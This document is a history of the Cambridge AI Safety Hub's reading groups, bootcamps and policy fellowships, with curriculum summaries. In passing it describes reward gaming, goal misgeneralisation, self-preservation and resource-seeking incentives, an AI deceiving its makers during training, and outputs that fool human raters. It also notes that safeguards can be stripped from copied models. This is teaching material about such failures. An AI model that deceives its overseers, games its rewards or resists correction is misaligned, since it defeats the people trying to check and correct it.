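# The Cambridge AI Safety Hub's Fellowships and Reading Groups, 2022–2024

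## The Cambridge course behind the reading groups, 2020–2022

The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) is a group of students and professionals in Cambridge, England, who work to reduce the risks from advanced artificial intelligence. It began in September 2022, according to *Cambridge AI Safety Hub is looking for full or part time* (Erlebach, 2023), an advertisement in which Hannah Erlebach, the group's only full-time organiser, sought a successor. Much of its teaching took the form of "fellowships", which were reading groups that people applied to join for several weeks, rather than salaried or research posts. Members read set articles at home and met weekly in a small discussion group called a cohort. Each cohort had the same facilitator throughout, who led the conversation and answered questions about the readings. For a six-week fellowship on AI policy in early 2024, CAISH planned cohorts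 of five to eight.

The format was older than CAISH, and so was the first reading list. Both came from AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course that another Cambridge organisation had started in 2021. (AGI is artificial general intelligence: roughly, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, as opposed to one narrow task.)

### From a discussion group to a course

That organisation was EA Cambridge, which the Cambridge Graduate Union lists as a local chapter of effective altruism, a movement of people trying to work out how their money or careers can help others most. In 2020 the city had one regular activity for people interested in AI safety, a group that read a paper or blog post and met to discuss it. Nobody had made clear whether newcomers needed to know machine learning, and many came once, got lost and did not return. Experienced members kept having to explain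 the same few concepts. Even the regulars had large gaps in their knowledge, because what they knew depended on which weeks they had attended.

Hear This Idea's *Dewi Erwan on BlueDot Impact and Scaling High-Impact Organisations* (2022) describes Dewi Erwan as a former executive director of EA Cambridge. In November 2020 he discussed the problem with Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind research engineer who was then a doctoral student at Cambridge. Ngo offered to put together a curriculum, and Erwan ran the programme around it. Erwan compared the existing situation to a world with no physics degrees, in which a physicist tells people to study quantum physics.

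They piloted the course from January to March 2021 with ten leaders of local AI safety groups around the world. Ngo and the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger each led a cohort of five for seven weeks. The pilot was partly meant to train the ten as facilitators for later rounds.

### The summer of 2021

Erwan expected about 50 applications for the next round but received more than 250, and attributed the surge partly to lockdowns. EA Cambridge accepted 168 participants, most of them outside the UK, and found 28 facilitators. The organisers ranked applicants by career stage and prior knowledge of AI safety and machine learning, then sorted them into cohorts of about five at a similar level. Facilitators could take a one-hour workshop that included role-playing a difficult discussion.

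Ngo opened the round in mid-July with an online talk on machine learning for those who needed it. Participants then met over Zoom for seven weekly discussions of an hour and a half, each with about two hours of reading beforehand. An optional project followed, taking about ten hours over four weeks. Some cohorts took a governance version of the course, which had different readings for the last three weeks. AI governance concerns the laws, institutions and agreements that shape how people build and use AI. Alignment, the subject of the main course, is the technical problem of getting an AI system to try to do what its operators want.

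About 120 participants, or 71%, attended at least three-quarters of their discussions. Only 83 people filled in the feedback form, and those who stop attending a course are less likely to fill in its forms, so the marks below are probably somewhat too high.

| What participants rated | Mean mark out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Likelihood of recommending the programme | 8.51 |
| Their facilitator | 8.41 |
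| Discussions | 7.80 |
| Speaker events | 7.76 |
| Readings | 7.48 |
| Project | 6.55 |
| Exercises | 5.74 |

Participants liked the company and the structure more than the homework. Many skipped the exercises because facilitators seldom brought them up, and most of the low marks for the project came from participants who had not finished one. After the course, respondents put their chance of a career in AI safety at 68% on average, and recalled it as 57.5% beforehand. The organisers asked for both numbers on the same form after the course because they suspected that applicants would exaggerate their commitment to get in. This removed that bias but made the earlier figure subject to recall bias. The course left 42% of respondents more worried about the risks from AI and 5% less worried, while about half did not change their view.

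Erwan published a long list of mistakes, most of which happened because one person ran nearly everything without a proper team. The application form asked vague, open questions, so applicants who wrote short answers fared worse than they deserved, and the organisers probably turned away good people. The scheduling software failed for anyone in India. The organisers explained the project properly only around week six, and a talk on how research has an effect took place when most participants had nearly finished their projects. Participants valued the people they met, but the programme held only two socials, with about ten guests at each. Some cohorts thrived, but a few dwindled to nothing, and Erwan thought the organisers should have broken up the failing groups sooner and moved the remaining members to other cohorts.

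### What participants read in 2022

The third round ran from January to March 2022 and had two tracks, alignment and governance. Ngo wrote the alignment curriculum, and organisers at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative wrote the governance curriculum with his help. *AI Governance Course*, which announced the governance track, described eight weeks of reading and discussion followed by a project. Cambridge EA's *Contribute by facilitating the AGI Safety Fundamentals* offered facilitators £800 each because demand had again outgrown the supply of people able to lead a discussion.

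Ngo kept revising the alignment list during the year. His late 2022 edition had an optional week 0 on machine learning, in which computers learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. A lecture and group exercises replaced the discussion that week. One exercise asked participants to explain why a neural network needs a "nonlinearity", a simple function *f* between its layers. With it, a small network computes W₂*f*(W₁x), where x is the input and each W is a table of adjustable numbers. Without it, the expression simplifies to (W₂W₁)x, which is a single linear map, and adding more layers still produces a single linear map.

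Week 1 was about AGI. Participants considered a definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and tried to write an alternative based on skills such as memory and planning. They read the computer scientist Rich Sutton's argument that general methods backed by large amounts of computation work better in the long run than methods that rely on human ingenuity. They also read a forecast that it would probably become feasible within four decades to train neural networks as large as a human brain that could do highly consequential work. Ngo warned groups against spending the whole session on when this would happen.

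Week 2, on goals and misalignment, was typical of the course. Its four core readings took 90 minutes by Ngo's estimates, which left about half an hour of the recommended preparation time for an exercise. The readings start from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and a formula, the reward function, scores the results. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues collected cases in which the formula was wrong. In one, researchers wanted a simulated robot to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The robot flipped the red block over instead. This kind of error in the reward function is called reward misspecification, or outer misalignment.

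Lauro Langosco and colleagues described a different failure. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level, and rewarded it for reaching the coin. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand end. The reward was correct, but the agent had still learned the wrong goal, a failure called goal misgeneralisation, or inner misalignment. A chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom then explained why such failures matter, arguing that almost any final goal gives a capable system reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. In the last reading, Ngo described how these problems might develop in systems built with present methods.

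One exercise was to explain why Krakovna's examples do not count as goal misgeneralisation, and to devise a toy experiment that would demonstrate it. The block-flipping robot does not count because it did exactly what it was rewarded for. For the experiment, a participant might propose training a cleaning robot only in rooms where all the litter is red. If the robot later ignores blue litter and collects red cushions, it has learned a goal that merely coincided with the right one during training.

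During the session, the facilitator could draw on a page of discussion prompts. One used the researcher Paul Christiano's definition that an AI is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Participants could discuss whether "wants" means what people say, what they think, or what they would think after much longer reflection, and what it would mean for an AI to be aligned with a group. Other prompts were to look for gaps in Bostrom's list of goals that nearly every agent would share, to consider how far humans are misaligned with the evolution that produced them, and to decide whether a chess program really has the goal of winning. These questions have no agreed answers, so the discussion depended a good deal on the facilitator.

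The following week, the course moved from faulty goals to catastrophe. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon described an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, while Christiano described two ways disaster could happen without one. Participants also considered why a developer would release a misaligned system. One listed answer was that the system might deceive its makers during training.

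Weeks 4 and 5 covered proposed remedies. The simplest is to have the AI copy people, which gives it little incentive to misbehave but makes it hard to surpass human ability. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the AI's behaviour and training rewards what they rate highly. This can produce better results than copying, but it also rewards behaviour that fools the raters. For tasks too hard for anyone to judge directly, participants studied ways of breaking the work into pieces that a person can check. One of these was debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge and a single false statement is supposed to lose the match. Cohorts played a version of this game themselves. Ngo acknowledged that researchers had tested the week 4 methods far better on real problems, that there were stronger reasons to think the week 5 methods would carry over to AGI, and that no method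 had both advantages.

Week 6 was devoted to interpretability, the attempt to work out what goes on inside a neural network. The readings included pictures of what single artificial neurons respond to, a method for editing a fact stored in a language model, and a study of how the game-playing system AlphaZero came to represent human chess concepts. Week 7 covered governance, career advice and agent foundations, a branch of mathematical theory about how an AI should reason when it is part of the world it reasons about. Four weeks later, participants presented their projects, in which they could build technical skills, summarise or criticise existing work, or try something new, such as looking for an unknown quirk in a language model.

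The course team later criticised how this worked in practice. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course impact*, which they wrote after leaving EA Cambridge, describes the 2022 curriculum as a static list of resources and its discussion plans as a few open-ended prompts. The team had made 342 offers from 450 applications, at a cost of about £440 a student, and had little idea who did the readings or attended. (The report counts this as the course's second iteration. Cambridge EA called it the third at the time, evidently including the ten-person trial.) The team was explaining why its newer courses were better, which gave it a reason to be hard on the old one. Still, the complaint about the prompts is fair, judging by the document itself, and a group that borrowed the curriculum would have had to supply the rest.

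### One course leaves, a local group starts

It is hard to tell how much of this teaching happened in person in Cambridge before CAISH existed. The summer 2021 round met on Zoom. For early 2022, Cambridge EA kept the programme virtual by default, with in-person cohorts in a participant's own region "where possible". Cambridge's was one of nine university groups that ran the alignment course in the first half of that year, but EA Cambridge was also running the worldwide course, so this does not prove that students met in person. BlueDot Impact's *About us* traces the enterprise to reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021. That fits poorly with a first round for group leaders around the world, and may be a loose reference to the older discussion group. Some cohorts probably met in person in early 2022, though none of these accounts gives a number of cohorts or students.

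By then the online course was outgrowing its host. Jamie Bernardi, a machine learning engineer turned independent researcher, had begun running it in 2021 and meant to continue his research alongside it. Bernardi (2023) recalled in *Jamie Bernardi*, an article for a Cambridge college magazine, that the courses soon took over. In August 2022 he, Erwan and Will Saunter founded BlueDot Impact with a seed grant from a philanthropic foundation. BlueDot Impact explained in its announcement that it was created to focus solely on the courses, which by then also covered alternative proteins. The same team ran the next alignment round, which again met online, from February to April 2023. BlueDot moved to London in 2023.

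CAISH began a month after BlueDot, with a much more local purpose. In its *Mission*, CAISH said it would bring together students, researchers and professionals in the city and focus on technical research, both doing it and getting more people to do it. Erlebach gives the month of the founding but not the circumstances, so calling CAISH a planned replacement for what EA Cambridge had lost would be a guess. CAISH did draw on the course, basing its own introductory reading groups on the AI Safety Fundamentals curriculum.

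## The first year, 2022–23: reading groups, research projects and bootcamps

Hannah Erlebach ran CAISH through its first academic year as its only full-time organiser. By July 2023, when Erlebach advertised for a successor, the group had run introductory reading groups, a research programme of supervised group projects and two machine learning bootcamps. The bootcamps are by far the best documented of these, probably because CAISH had to advertise them to people outside Cambridge.

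### The reading groups

Erlebach describes the reading groups in a single line, which names the AI Safety Fundamentals curriculum but gives no terms, facilitators or number of weeks. In *Signup for our Technical AI Safety course*, the student group AISIG listed CAISH among the groups whose facilitators had chosen the alignment version of the course. This listing is weak evidence because AISIG was advertising its own course, but it fits CAISH's stated focus on technical research.

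The exact reading list is also uncertain. A new edition replaced Ngo's 2022 curriculum for 2023, so students who joined in the autumn may have read different articles from those who joined after Christmas. BlueDot Impact asked participants in its online course of early 2023 for about four hours a week over eight weeks, followed by a four-week project. A Cambridge teaching term also lasts eight weeks, but CAISH may have shortened the course.

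CAISH does not appear to have published how many people joined its reading groups in 2022–23 or 2023–24. It gave the size of a cohort for the policy fellowship of early 2024, but not the number of cohorts.

### The January camp

Someone who had finished the readings could explain why a badly chosen reward misleads an AI system, but might never have trained one. Many kinds of technical safety research require knowing how to train these systems, so Erlebach, Nathan Barnard, Joe Hardie and Quratul Zainab arranged a camp with CAISH to teach it. *Apply for the ML Winter Camp in Cambridge, UK [2-10 Jan]* invited people with strong mathematics and little or no experience of machine learning to Cambridge for nine days in January 2023. The organisers preferred applicants who could program and who knew as much about AI safety as someone who had completed the AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum,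 though neither was essential. This preference suggests that they saw the camp as a step after a reading group.

Up to 20 participants could attend in person, staying at Emmanuel College and working in a Sidney Street office shared by the city's effective altruism and AI safety groups. The organisers also offered online places, but they expected learning online to be much harder and set a higher bar for online applicants. In a second version of the advertisement, Barnard and colleagues warned that weaker programmers would have to teach themselves the Python they needed before they arrived.

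The material came from the first two weeks of MLAB, a bootcamp created by Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation in California. This was a lot to fit into nine days. Participants worked through the material themselves while mentors answered questions and explained ideas. Mentors could earn £200 for a full day or £100 for a half day. Participants were unpaid, but the organisers could cover travel costs for those who needed it.

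When the Cambridge AI Safety Hub advertised the next camp in February, it reported that 125 people had applied for the 20 places in January. The camp was open to people from anywhere in the world, and participants ranged from first-year undergraduates to experienced software engineers, so the figure doesn't show how many Cambridge students wanted the training or how many people moved on to it from the Hub's reading groups.

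Barnard and colleagues suggested that applicants in the United States and Canada also consider a winter bootcamp in Boston or Berkeley. That bootcamp was run by the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, which Kuhan, Trevor and colleagues had recently founded. Despite its similar name, the initiative is separate from the Cambridge AI Safety Hub and is named after Cambridge, Massachusetts.

### What the participants thought of it

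In feedback CAISH collected at the end of the January camp, participants put their likelihood of recommending it at 93% on average. Everyone found it at least as good as expected, 82% found it better than expected, and 24% found it much better. 94% thought the camp was more valuable than what they would otherwise have done with the time, and 71% thought it was much more valuable.

CAISH did not publish the number of replies, but it was probably 17, the only total up to 25 that produces all four percentages (14 of 17 is 82%, four is 24%, 16 is 94% and 12 is 71%). If so, all but one of the respondents thought the camp was a better use of their time than the alternative, and one changed answer would have moved any of these percentages by about six points.

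These answers are good evidence that participants were glad they went, but much weaker evidence of what the camp achieved, because none of the published results measured skill. To judge whether the camp was better than the alternative, participants had to compare days they had just spent among new friends with what they might otherwise have done in early January, such as revising or taking a holiday. It was also too early to know whether the skills would last or lead to a job. CAISH had turned away about 100 applicants, so a year later it could have compared those who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out. The comparison would have been rough with so few participants, but it would have been better evidence of the camp's effect than their satisfaction was.

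Later that month, Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons, held one on interpretability. Teams formed from the January camp's participants and mentors took first and second place, according to the Cambridge AI Safety Hub.

The winning team studied how the language model GPT-2 chooses between "a" and "an" before it has produced the word that follows. They gave it one sentence about picking fruit from an apple tree and another about a lemon tree. They then copied internal values from the apple run into the lemon run, layer by layer, to see where the copying changed the prediction. They found a single neuron that was crucial for predicting "an". The runners-up, including Chris Mathwin, looked for the parts of a smaller version of GPT-2 that predict a pronoun of the right gender.

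That is impressive work for a weekend. But the hackathon drew only 15 entries, and CAISH did not separate the participants' contributions from their mentors'. People admitted to such a selective camp might also have done well without it.

### The spring bootcamp

The next camp, the Cambridge ML for Alignment Bootcamp (CaMLAB), was due to run from 26 March to 8 April 2023. CAISH planned to take 20 to 25 people and expected at least as much competition for places as in January. The camp was free and included accommodation and some help with travel.

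Applicants to this bootcamp had to know Python and basic linear algebra (the mathematics of vectors and matrices), whereas in January programming had only been desirable. CAISH no longer asked for a background in AI safety, so the bootcamp was now less of a follow-up to the reading groups. It welcomed people who were interested in alignment but not committed to it, and people in AI governance who wanted to understand the technology better.

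Those who got in had to complete 12 to 24 hours of preparation, and CAISH advised them to set aside at least three full days for it. CAISH planned ten days of programming to follow, with a weekend in the middle for rest and optional social events.

| Day | Planned topic | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A simple raytracer | Calculating where rays of light meet objects, as practice with PyTorch, a programming library for machine learning |
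| 2 | Array handling, convolutions and convolutional networks | Sliding a small grid of numbers across an image to pick out patterns such as edges |
| 3 | Build a ResNet | Making an image-recognition network with shortcuts that carry information past some of its layers |
| 4 | Build a backpropagation framework | Writing code that calculates how each adjustable number in a network affects its error |
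| 5 | Training, optimisers and hyperparameter search | Choosing how a network learns, including how large a correction it makes at each step |
| 6–7 | Weekend | Rest |
| 8 | Build a GPT | Making a language model that predicts the next piece of text |
| 9–10 | Mechanistic interpretability of transformers | Tracing how a model of the GPT type arrives at its predictions |
| 11–12 | Reinforcement learning | Training a system by trial and error with a reward |

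The course went into low-level detail. Day 4, for example, covered backpropagation, which PyTorch performs automatically and most programmers never need to write themselves. A simple case is a network with one adjustable number, *w*, which multiplies an input *x* to predict a target *y*. Its squared error is (*wx* − *y*)². Suppose *x* is 2, *y* is 10 and *w* starts at 3. The network predicts 6, and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error with respect to *w* is 2*x*(*wx* − *y*), here −16, so increasing *w* will reduce the error. If the program multiplies the slope by a step size of 0.1 and subtracts the result from *w*, then *w* rises to 4.6. The prediction becomes 9.2 and the squared error falls to 0.64.

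A real network has adjustable numbers in many layers, and a number in an early layer affects the error only through the layers after it. The program therefore starts at the error and works backwards, using the chain rule from school calculus to multiply the slopes together. The choice of step size, part of the work on day 5, also matters. With a step of 0.3 in the same example, *w* would jump to 7.8 and the squared error would rise to 31.36, nearly double its starting value.

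CAISH planned for participants to spend the bootcamp's final two days programming a reinforcement learning system. The 2022 reading list included an example of such a system, a block-flipping robot, and reading group participants discussed why systems like it might go wrong.

CAISH hired paid teaching assistants to give short lectures each morning, answer questions during the day, help with the preparatory work online and set up the computers. It particularly wanted people who had completed MLAB or one of the winter camps. Rudolf Laine, who had attended the original MLAB before mentoring in January, found debugging other people's code "surprisingly fun and rewarding".

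The camp worked from an existing curriculum, so its main advantage over studying alone may have been having someone to ask. In January, participants had programmed in pairs. Richard Ren, an undergraduate at the University of Pennsylvania who took part, said that help from mentors and other participants made the time at least three to five times as productive as studying the same material alone. He also said he changed his view of a policy career after talking to someone with a doctorate in economics. CAISH chose these testimonials for an advertisement, so they may not be typical.

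That July, Erlebach counted two bootcamps among CAISH's activities, so the spring camp went ahead. CAISH had warned that the syllabus would probably change, so the camp may not have followed the timetable above.

### The research projects and an uncertain grant

The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) described its courses as a pipeline into its research on a later version of its home page. If it already saw them that way in 2022–23, the courses were meant to prepare people for its supervised group projects. Herbie Bradley, then a second-year doctoral student at Cambridge, was one of the supervisors. ERA Fellowship's *2023 Mentors* describes him as supervising several AI safety projects through CAISH, as well as projects with Cambridge master's students. Bradley also worked at EleutherAI, a research group that studies large language models. His interests included interpretability, training with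 human feedback and AI governance, but his biography does not give the subjects of the CAISH projects.

Bradley is the only supervisor whose name is public, though CAISH had plenty of researchers nearby to ask. Erlebach considered their proximity one of the hub's strengths and singled out David Krueger's lab. Krueger's doctoral students included Lauro Langosco, whose experiment with the moved coin was on the 2022 reading list.

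A small grant may have funded a CAISH project. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a report on grants by the Long-Term Future Fund, lists $5,613 awarded in January 2023 to David Quarel for a project with "the Cambridge AI Safety group". The group planned experiments to demonstrate deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well during training because doing so serves some other goal. But the name could equally refer to a university research group, so the project may have had nothing to do with CAISH.

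It is also unclear who funded the student projects. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, recommended £21,200 to Cambridge Effective Altruism for Cambridge AI Safety Labs, a programme lasting several weeks that would pair experienced supervisors with students researching AI safety. The description closely resembles CAISH's programme, but it is undated and does not mention CAISH. The grant's dollar value implies an exchange rate of about $1.19 to the pound, which matches several points between July 2022 and March 2023. The grant could therefore have supported CAISH's projects or an earlier programme that Cambridge Effective Altruism had planned before CAISH existed. A separate Open Philanthropy grant of £37,359 went to a different organisation, the similarly named AI Safety Hub, for its own Safety Labs.

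### The search for a successor

Erlebach was leaving to work on other things and was willing to hand the hub over to one person or a group. The advertisement appeared on 15 July 2023, six days before the deadline, but anyone who needed longer could write to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Candidates had to apply for funding through Open Philanthropy's University Organiser Fellowship. Erlebach hoped for decisions by early August and expected the new organisers to start in September. The group had use of the Meridian Office, a shared workspace in central Cambridge, and Erlebach thought it had a lot of room to grow.

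## The second year, 2023–24: new organisers and a policy fellowship

CAISH does not appear to have announced who took over from Hannah Erlebach in September 2023. Erlebach had referred candidates to Open Philanthropy's University Organiser Fellowship for funding, so that programme probably paid the new organisers. Harrison (2025) wrote *What I Love About AI Safety Fieldbuilding at Cambridge* after about six months as a co-director, and so must have started after the 2023–24 academic year. Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge AI Safety Hub operating costs* lists a grant of £164,884 for events, programmes, fellowships, retreats and salaries. The grant is undated, but its dollar value implies a rate of about $1.27 to the pound. That rate recurred between the summer of 2023 and the end of 2024, so the money may have supported 2023–24 or the following year.

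### The Lent policy fellowship

The best-documented activity of the year is a reading group on AI policy. CAISH scheduled it for six weeks of Lent, the spring term, from the week of 5 February to the week of 11 March. The advertisement for facilitators gives no year, but 5 February and 11 March are both Mondays only in a leap year, which points to 2024. Cohorts of five to eight were to meet weekly in the Meridian office, at a time the facilitator chose. CAISH offered facilitators two paid hours a week and dinner. It wanted people who knew the material and preferably had taught before. It preferred facilitators in Cambridge but would accept remote ones.

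CAISH said past participants included master's students in AI ethics and technology policy, undergraduates and graduates in law and economics, and a few people with technical backgrounds in AI. It may have meant people from an earlier round of the same fellowship, perhaps in autumn 2023, or from its other reading groups. Either way, the policy fellowship offered something to students who did not want to become machine learning researchers. CAISH's mission statement had committed it to technical research, but by early 2025 it described its work as "technical and policy research".

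### Growth, proliferation and computing power

CAISH named three of the fellowship's topics: explosive growth caused by AI, the spread of dangerous AI, and compute governance.

Explosive growth means an economy that grows many times faster than today's. The argument for it starts from a loop that ran through much of history. Higher output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because a company with money for more chips can run more copies of an AI researcher without waiting for children to grow up.

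Suppose the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy and starts at 3% a year. Output after *t* years is then Y₀/(1 − 0.03*t*), where Y₀ is the starting output. The first doubling takes about 17 years, the second about eight and the third about four, and after 33 years the formula reaches infinity. At a constant 3%, every doubling would take 23 years. No real economy can become infinite, so the formula must fail at some point. The dispute is over how far growth would get before it was limited by energy shortages, slow physical experiments, regulation or work that only people can do.

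Students of the earlier alignment course could also have come across this argument. The optional readings in Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* included David Roodman's extrapolation from the history of world output, which predicts a dramatic acceleration within decades, and Robin Hanson's forecast of an economy that doubles every few weeks. Ngo thought Roodman's forecast mattered less than the weaker claim behind it, that history gives no strong reason to rule out very rapid growth. Even this is enough to worry a policymaker, because the economy could be transformed in the several years a legislature may take to pass a law.

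The second topic, proliferation, arises because a trained AI model is a file of numbers. Creating the file may cost a fortune, but anyone who steals or downloads it can copy it for almost nothing and often remove its safeguards with further training. Governments could demand better security from developers or restrict which models they publish. Developers could also let people use a model over the internet without releasing the file. The objection is that outside researchers need access to models to find faults in them, and that tight restrictions leave a few companies in control of a powerful technology.

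Compute governance is a more physical approach. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make and which are much easier to count than ideas or software. *Week 7*, part of a course at MIT, lists visibility, allocation and enforcement as the uses of compute governance. A government can find out who is training large models, direct computing power towards uses it favours, and withhold chips from those who break the rules.

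President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was an example of the first. It required companies to report any training run that used more than 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would take about 290 days to reach that threshold. A fixed threshold becomes less effective as training methods improve, because a developer who gets the same abilities from a tenth of the computation may no longer have to report the training run.

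### Harvard, Oxford and when to do the reading

CAISH's advertisement linked to a syllabus, but no copy appears to be public now, and it is unclear whose readings the fellowship used. CAISH described the fellowship's subject as the "foundational policy and governance issues" raised by advanced AI. Nearly the same description appears in *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship*, which the AI Safety Student Team (AISST) at Harvard wrote about its equivalent course, and in *Policy Fellowship*, from another student group, CAIAC, so organisers were evidently sharing the wording. Some shared readings too. BASIS told its participants that it had adopted Harvard's curriculum, but CAISH did not credit anyone.

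The evidence that BlueDot's governance course was the source is even weaker. *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)* (Reynolds, 2023) lists a review of the arguments about explosive growth among the course's readings, but one shared topic is little evidence of a link.

Harvard's policy and technical fellowships each ran for eight weeks, with a two-hour meeting each week and a free meal. There was no work outside the meetings, except that the team expected participants in the technical course to work through an introduction to machine learning. According to AISST's *Technical AI Safety Fellowship*, more than 100 people had applied each semester and about half had got in.

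AISST's draft syllabus for its policy fellowship gave a reading time for each item. The third week, on safety standards and regulation, set aside 55 minutes for a paper on regulating the most advanced AI, with a break for discussion partway through, and 15 minutes for Biden's executive order. That left 50 minutes of a two-hour meeting for everything else, or about six minutes per person in a group of eight.

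This is the main drawback of reading in the session, and it is considerable. Slow readers also hold up fast ones. But everyone in the room has read the text and still remembers it, which organisers who set homework can't count on. Busy students may also be more likely to apply for a course that takes one evening a week. By then, the Centre for Effective Altruism (2023) was directing local groups to a version of the alignment curriculum that fitted all the reading into a two-hour meeting. CAISH could therefore have used either format, and it is unclear from its advertisement for the policy fellowship which it chose. Two paid hours a week and a dinner look rather like Harvard's format, but they would also fit a group that read beforehand.

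Oxford's student group, OAISI, chose to have participants read during the session. For its fellowship in early 2025, a year after CAISH's, it planned six weekly two-hour meetings, again with cohorts of five to eight, and asked its paid facilitators to bring printed readings and snacks. Participants spent the first three weeks on the risks. Those OAISI accepted for the second half then specialised in technical or governance work. Newcomers therefore did not have to choose a specialism before they knew anything about it, but they had only three weeks to study possible solutions.

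A six-week course suits Oxford and Cambridge, where terms last eight weeks, because organisers need time at the start to recruit people and sort them into groups. Harvard's longer semester has room for an eight-week course. A shorter course is easier to finish but covers much less. Six two-hour meetings take 12 hours and eight take 16, while Ngo's seven discussion weeks, with two hours of preparation for each 90-minute meeting, took more than 24.

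Ngo had recommended groups of four to six people. Smaller groups give each person more time to speak, but a few absences affect them more. One participant in BlueDot's March 2024 online course complained that only two or three people in the cohort came regularly.

### The introductory fellowship and its changing source

CAISH also ran an introductory fellowship on AI safety, about which it published much less. CAISH's undated *Membership Application* names the fellowship and also mentions the UK AI Safety Institute, which had that name only from November 2023 to February 2025, so the fellowship probably existed in 2023–24. Its length, readings and group sizes do not seem to be public. If it was still based on the AI Safety Fundamentals curriculum, as CAISH's first reading groups were, its content depended on which edition the organisers used.

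BlueDot had reorganised the curriculum for 2023. The new edition (BlueDot Impact, 2023) expanded Ngo's single week on faulty goals into two, one on badly specified rewards and one on wrong goals that a system learns from good rewards. It also added a week on adversarial techniques for overseeing AI systems whose work is hard for people to judge, and removed the theoretical subject of agent foundations from the main programme. Reynolds (2023), in *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, recorded governance as the default for the last week and agent foundations as an alternative.

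The next edition came a year later. BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan* (2024), a set of instructions for facilitators of the March course, shows how much that edition differed from Ngo's 2022 version.

| Topic | Ngo, 2022 | BlueDot Impact, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning basics | Optional week with a lecture and group exercises | Preliminary reading and exercises, with no discussion of them |
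| Advanced AI | A week on what AGI is and why it might arrive | A session on the effects of such systems and how ready the world is |
| Why AI might be dangerous | Two weeks, on faulty goals and on routes to catastrophe | One session, with case studies |
| Learning from feedback | A week that also covered imitation of people | A session on feedback from people or from other AI systems |
| Supervising hard tasks | A week on breaking tasks up, including debate | A session on scalable oversight, the same problem under a broader name |
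| Interpretability | A week on neurons and human concepts | A session on the mechanisms inside networks |
| Governance | Part of the last week | A whole session on technical approaches |
| Agent foundations | Part of the last week | No session |
| Careers | Part of the last week | A whole session |
| Projects | Four weeks of work, then a presentation | Four weekly meetings |

The 2024 edition spent less time on the case for worrying about AI and more on what participants could do about it. This makes sense for a course meant to lead to jobs, but it left participants less time to test the arguments on which all the later sessions depended. Some people in the field were also disappointed that the course dropped agent foundations. One commenter on *How educational courses help build fields* was tempted to start a separate course on conceptual alignment, partly because BlueDot had removed the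 subject.

BlueDot changed the meetings even more than the readings. Ngo had given facilitators a page of questions for a 90-minute conversation. BlueDot gave them a 110-minute timetable with blocks as short as two minutes. In one exercise, participants each researched a case of an AI system going wrong, then paired off. One partner explained a case to the other from memory in seven minutes before they swapped roles. Back in the group, each person called on had to explain their partner's case and decide whether the fault lay in the reward or in what the system had learned from it.

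The first session included a role-play in which only the cohort knew that a fictional company was about to release an AI system that could do many remote jobs. Participants had 20 minutes to agree on a plan. The facilitator then told them that they had persuaded world leaders too late to stop the release. In the scenario, North Korea had stolen the model and was threatening to cause serious harm with it unless the United States helped expand North Korea's nuclear arsenal.

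In *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, Jones (2024) reported that participants in the online course particularly liked teaching each other. Votes on controversial statements worked less well because people agreed too much. 74% of participants attended the last discussion session, compared with an estimated 44% in the previous round, and 36% submitted a project, up from 17%. The new activities may explain some of the improvement, but BlueDot had also changed the readings and projects, and the 2024 course was one discussion session shorter.

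In June 2024 BlueDot revised the course again. According to BlueDot Impact's *June 2024 alignment course updates* (2024), participants had confused the preliminary week on machine learning with the icebreaker held at the same time, so the team moved the week's essential material into the first session. The team also added a session on making models resist attack, removing dangerous knowledge from them, and preventing harm from systems that might be misaligned. It stopped reshuffling cohorts before the projects, which had separated people from the groups they knew.

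CAISH may not have adopted any of these changes. The March 2024 course began as Lent term was ending, so a Cambridge group that followed BlueDot's current edition in the autumn or spring would have read the 2023 version. Only a group in the summer term could easily have used the new one. By then, CAISH had certainly changed its own programme by offering policy as a separate fellowship and running it for six weeks.

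### From fellow to member

People who finished the introductory fellowship could apply to become members of CAISH. CAISH asked applicants for a good knowledge of AI safety and gave completing this fellowship as an example of how to show it, so people who had studied elsewhere could apparently apply too. CAISH did not mention the policy fellowship as an example, but people who completed it might also have qualified.

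Members met regularly to read papers and discuss research with guests, who included David Krueger of Cambridge, Neel Nanda of DeepMind, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research (which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour) and Alan Chan of the governance research organisation GovAI. Members also had priority when applying for office desks, research programmes, bootcamps and a winter weekend of research discussions with outside speakers. Priority did not guarantee a place, but it could help considerably with a programme as oversubscribed as the January 2023 camp.

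## Later programmes and participants' careers, 2024–2026

By early 2025, the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) was offering newcomers the *AI Safety & Strategy Fast Track*, which resembled a short lecture course with a test partway through more than a reading group. It took three to five hours a week for six weeks, including preparation, assignments and social events. Students, academics and working professionals could apply without any background in AI. CAISH expected nearly all of them to live in Cambridge or London, because every workshop was in person.

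Participants began with one to three introductory workshops led by a facilitator. Only those who attended and did the assignments satisfactorily could continue, and CAISH warned that some would not. Those who continued had to attend at least four specialised workshops and lectures of their choice. Some involved programming in Python and others dealt with policy. One advertised question was whether sanctions on the semiconductor industry would worsen or ease the race between major powers to develop AI. Sanctions can slow a rival down, but they also give it a reason to build its own chip industry and to distrust any later safety agreement. Another question was whether formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, could make AI safer. This is difficult because nobody knows how to write a complete specification of "harmless".

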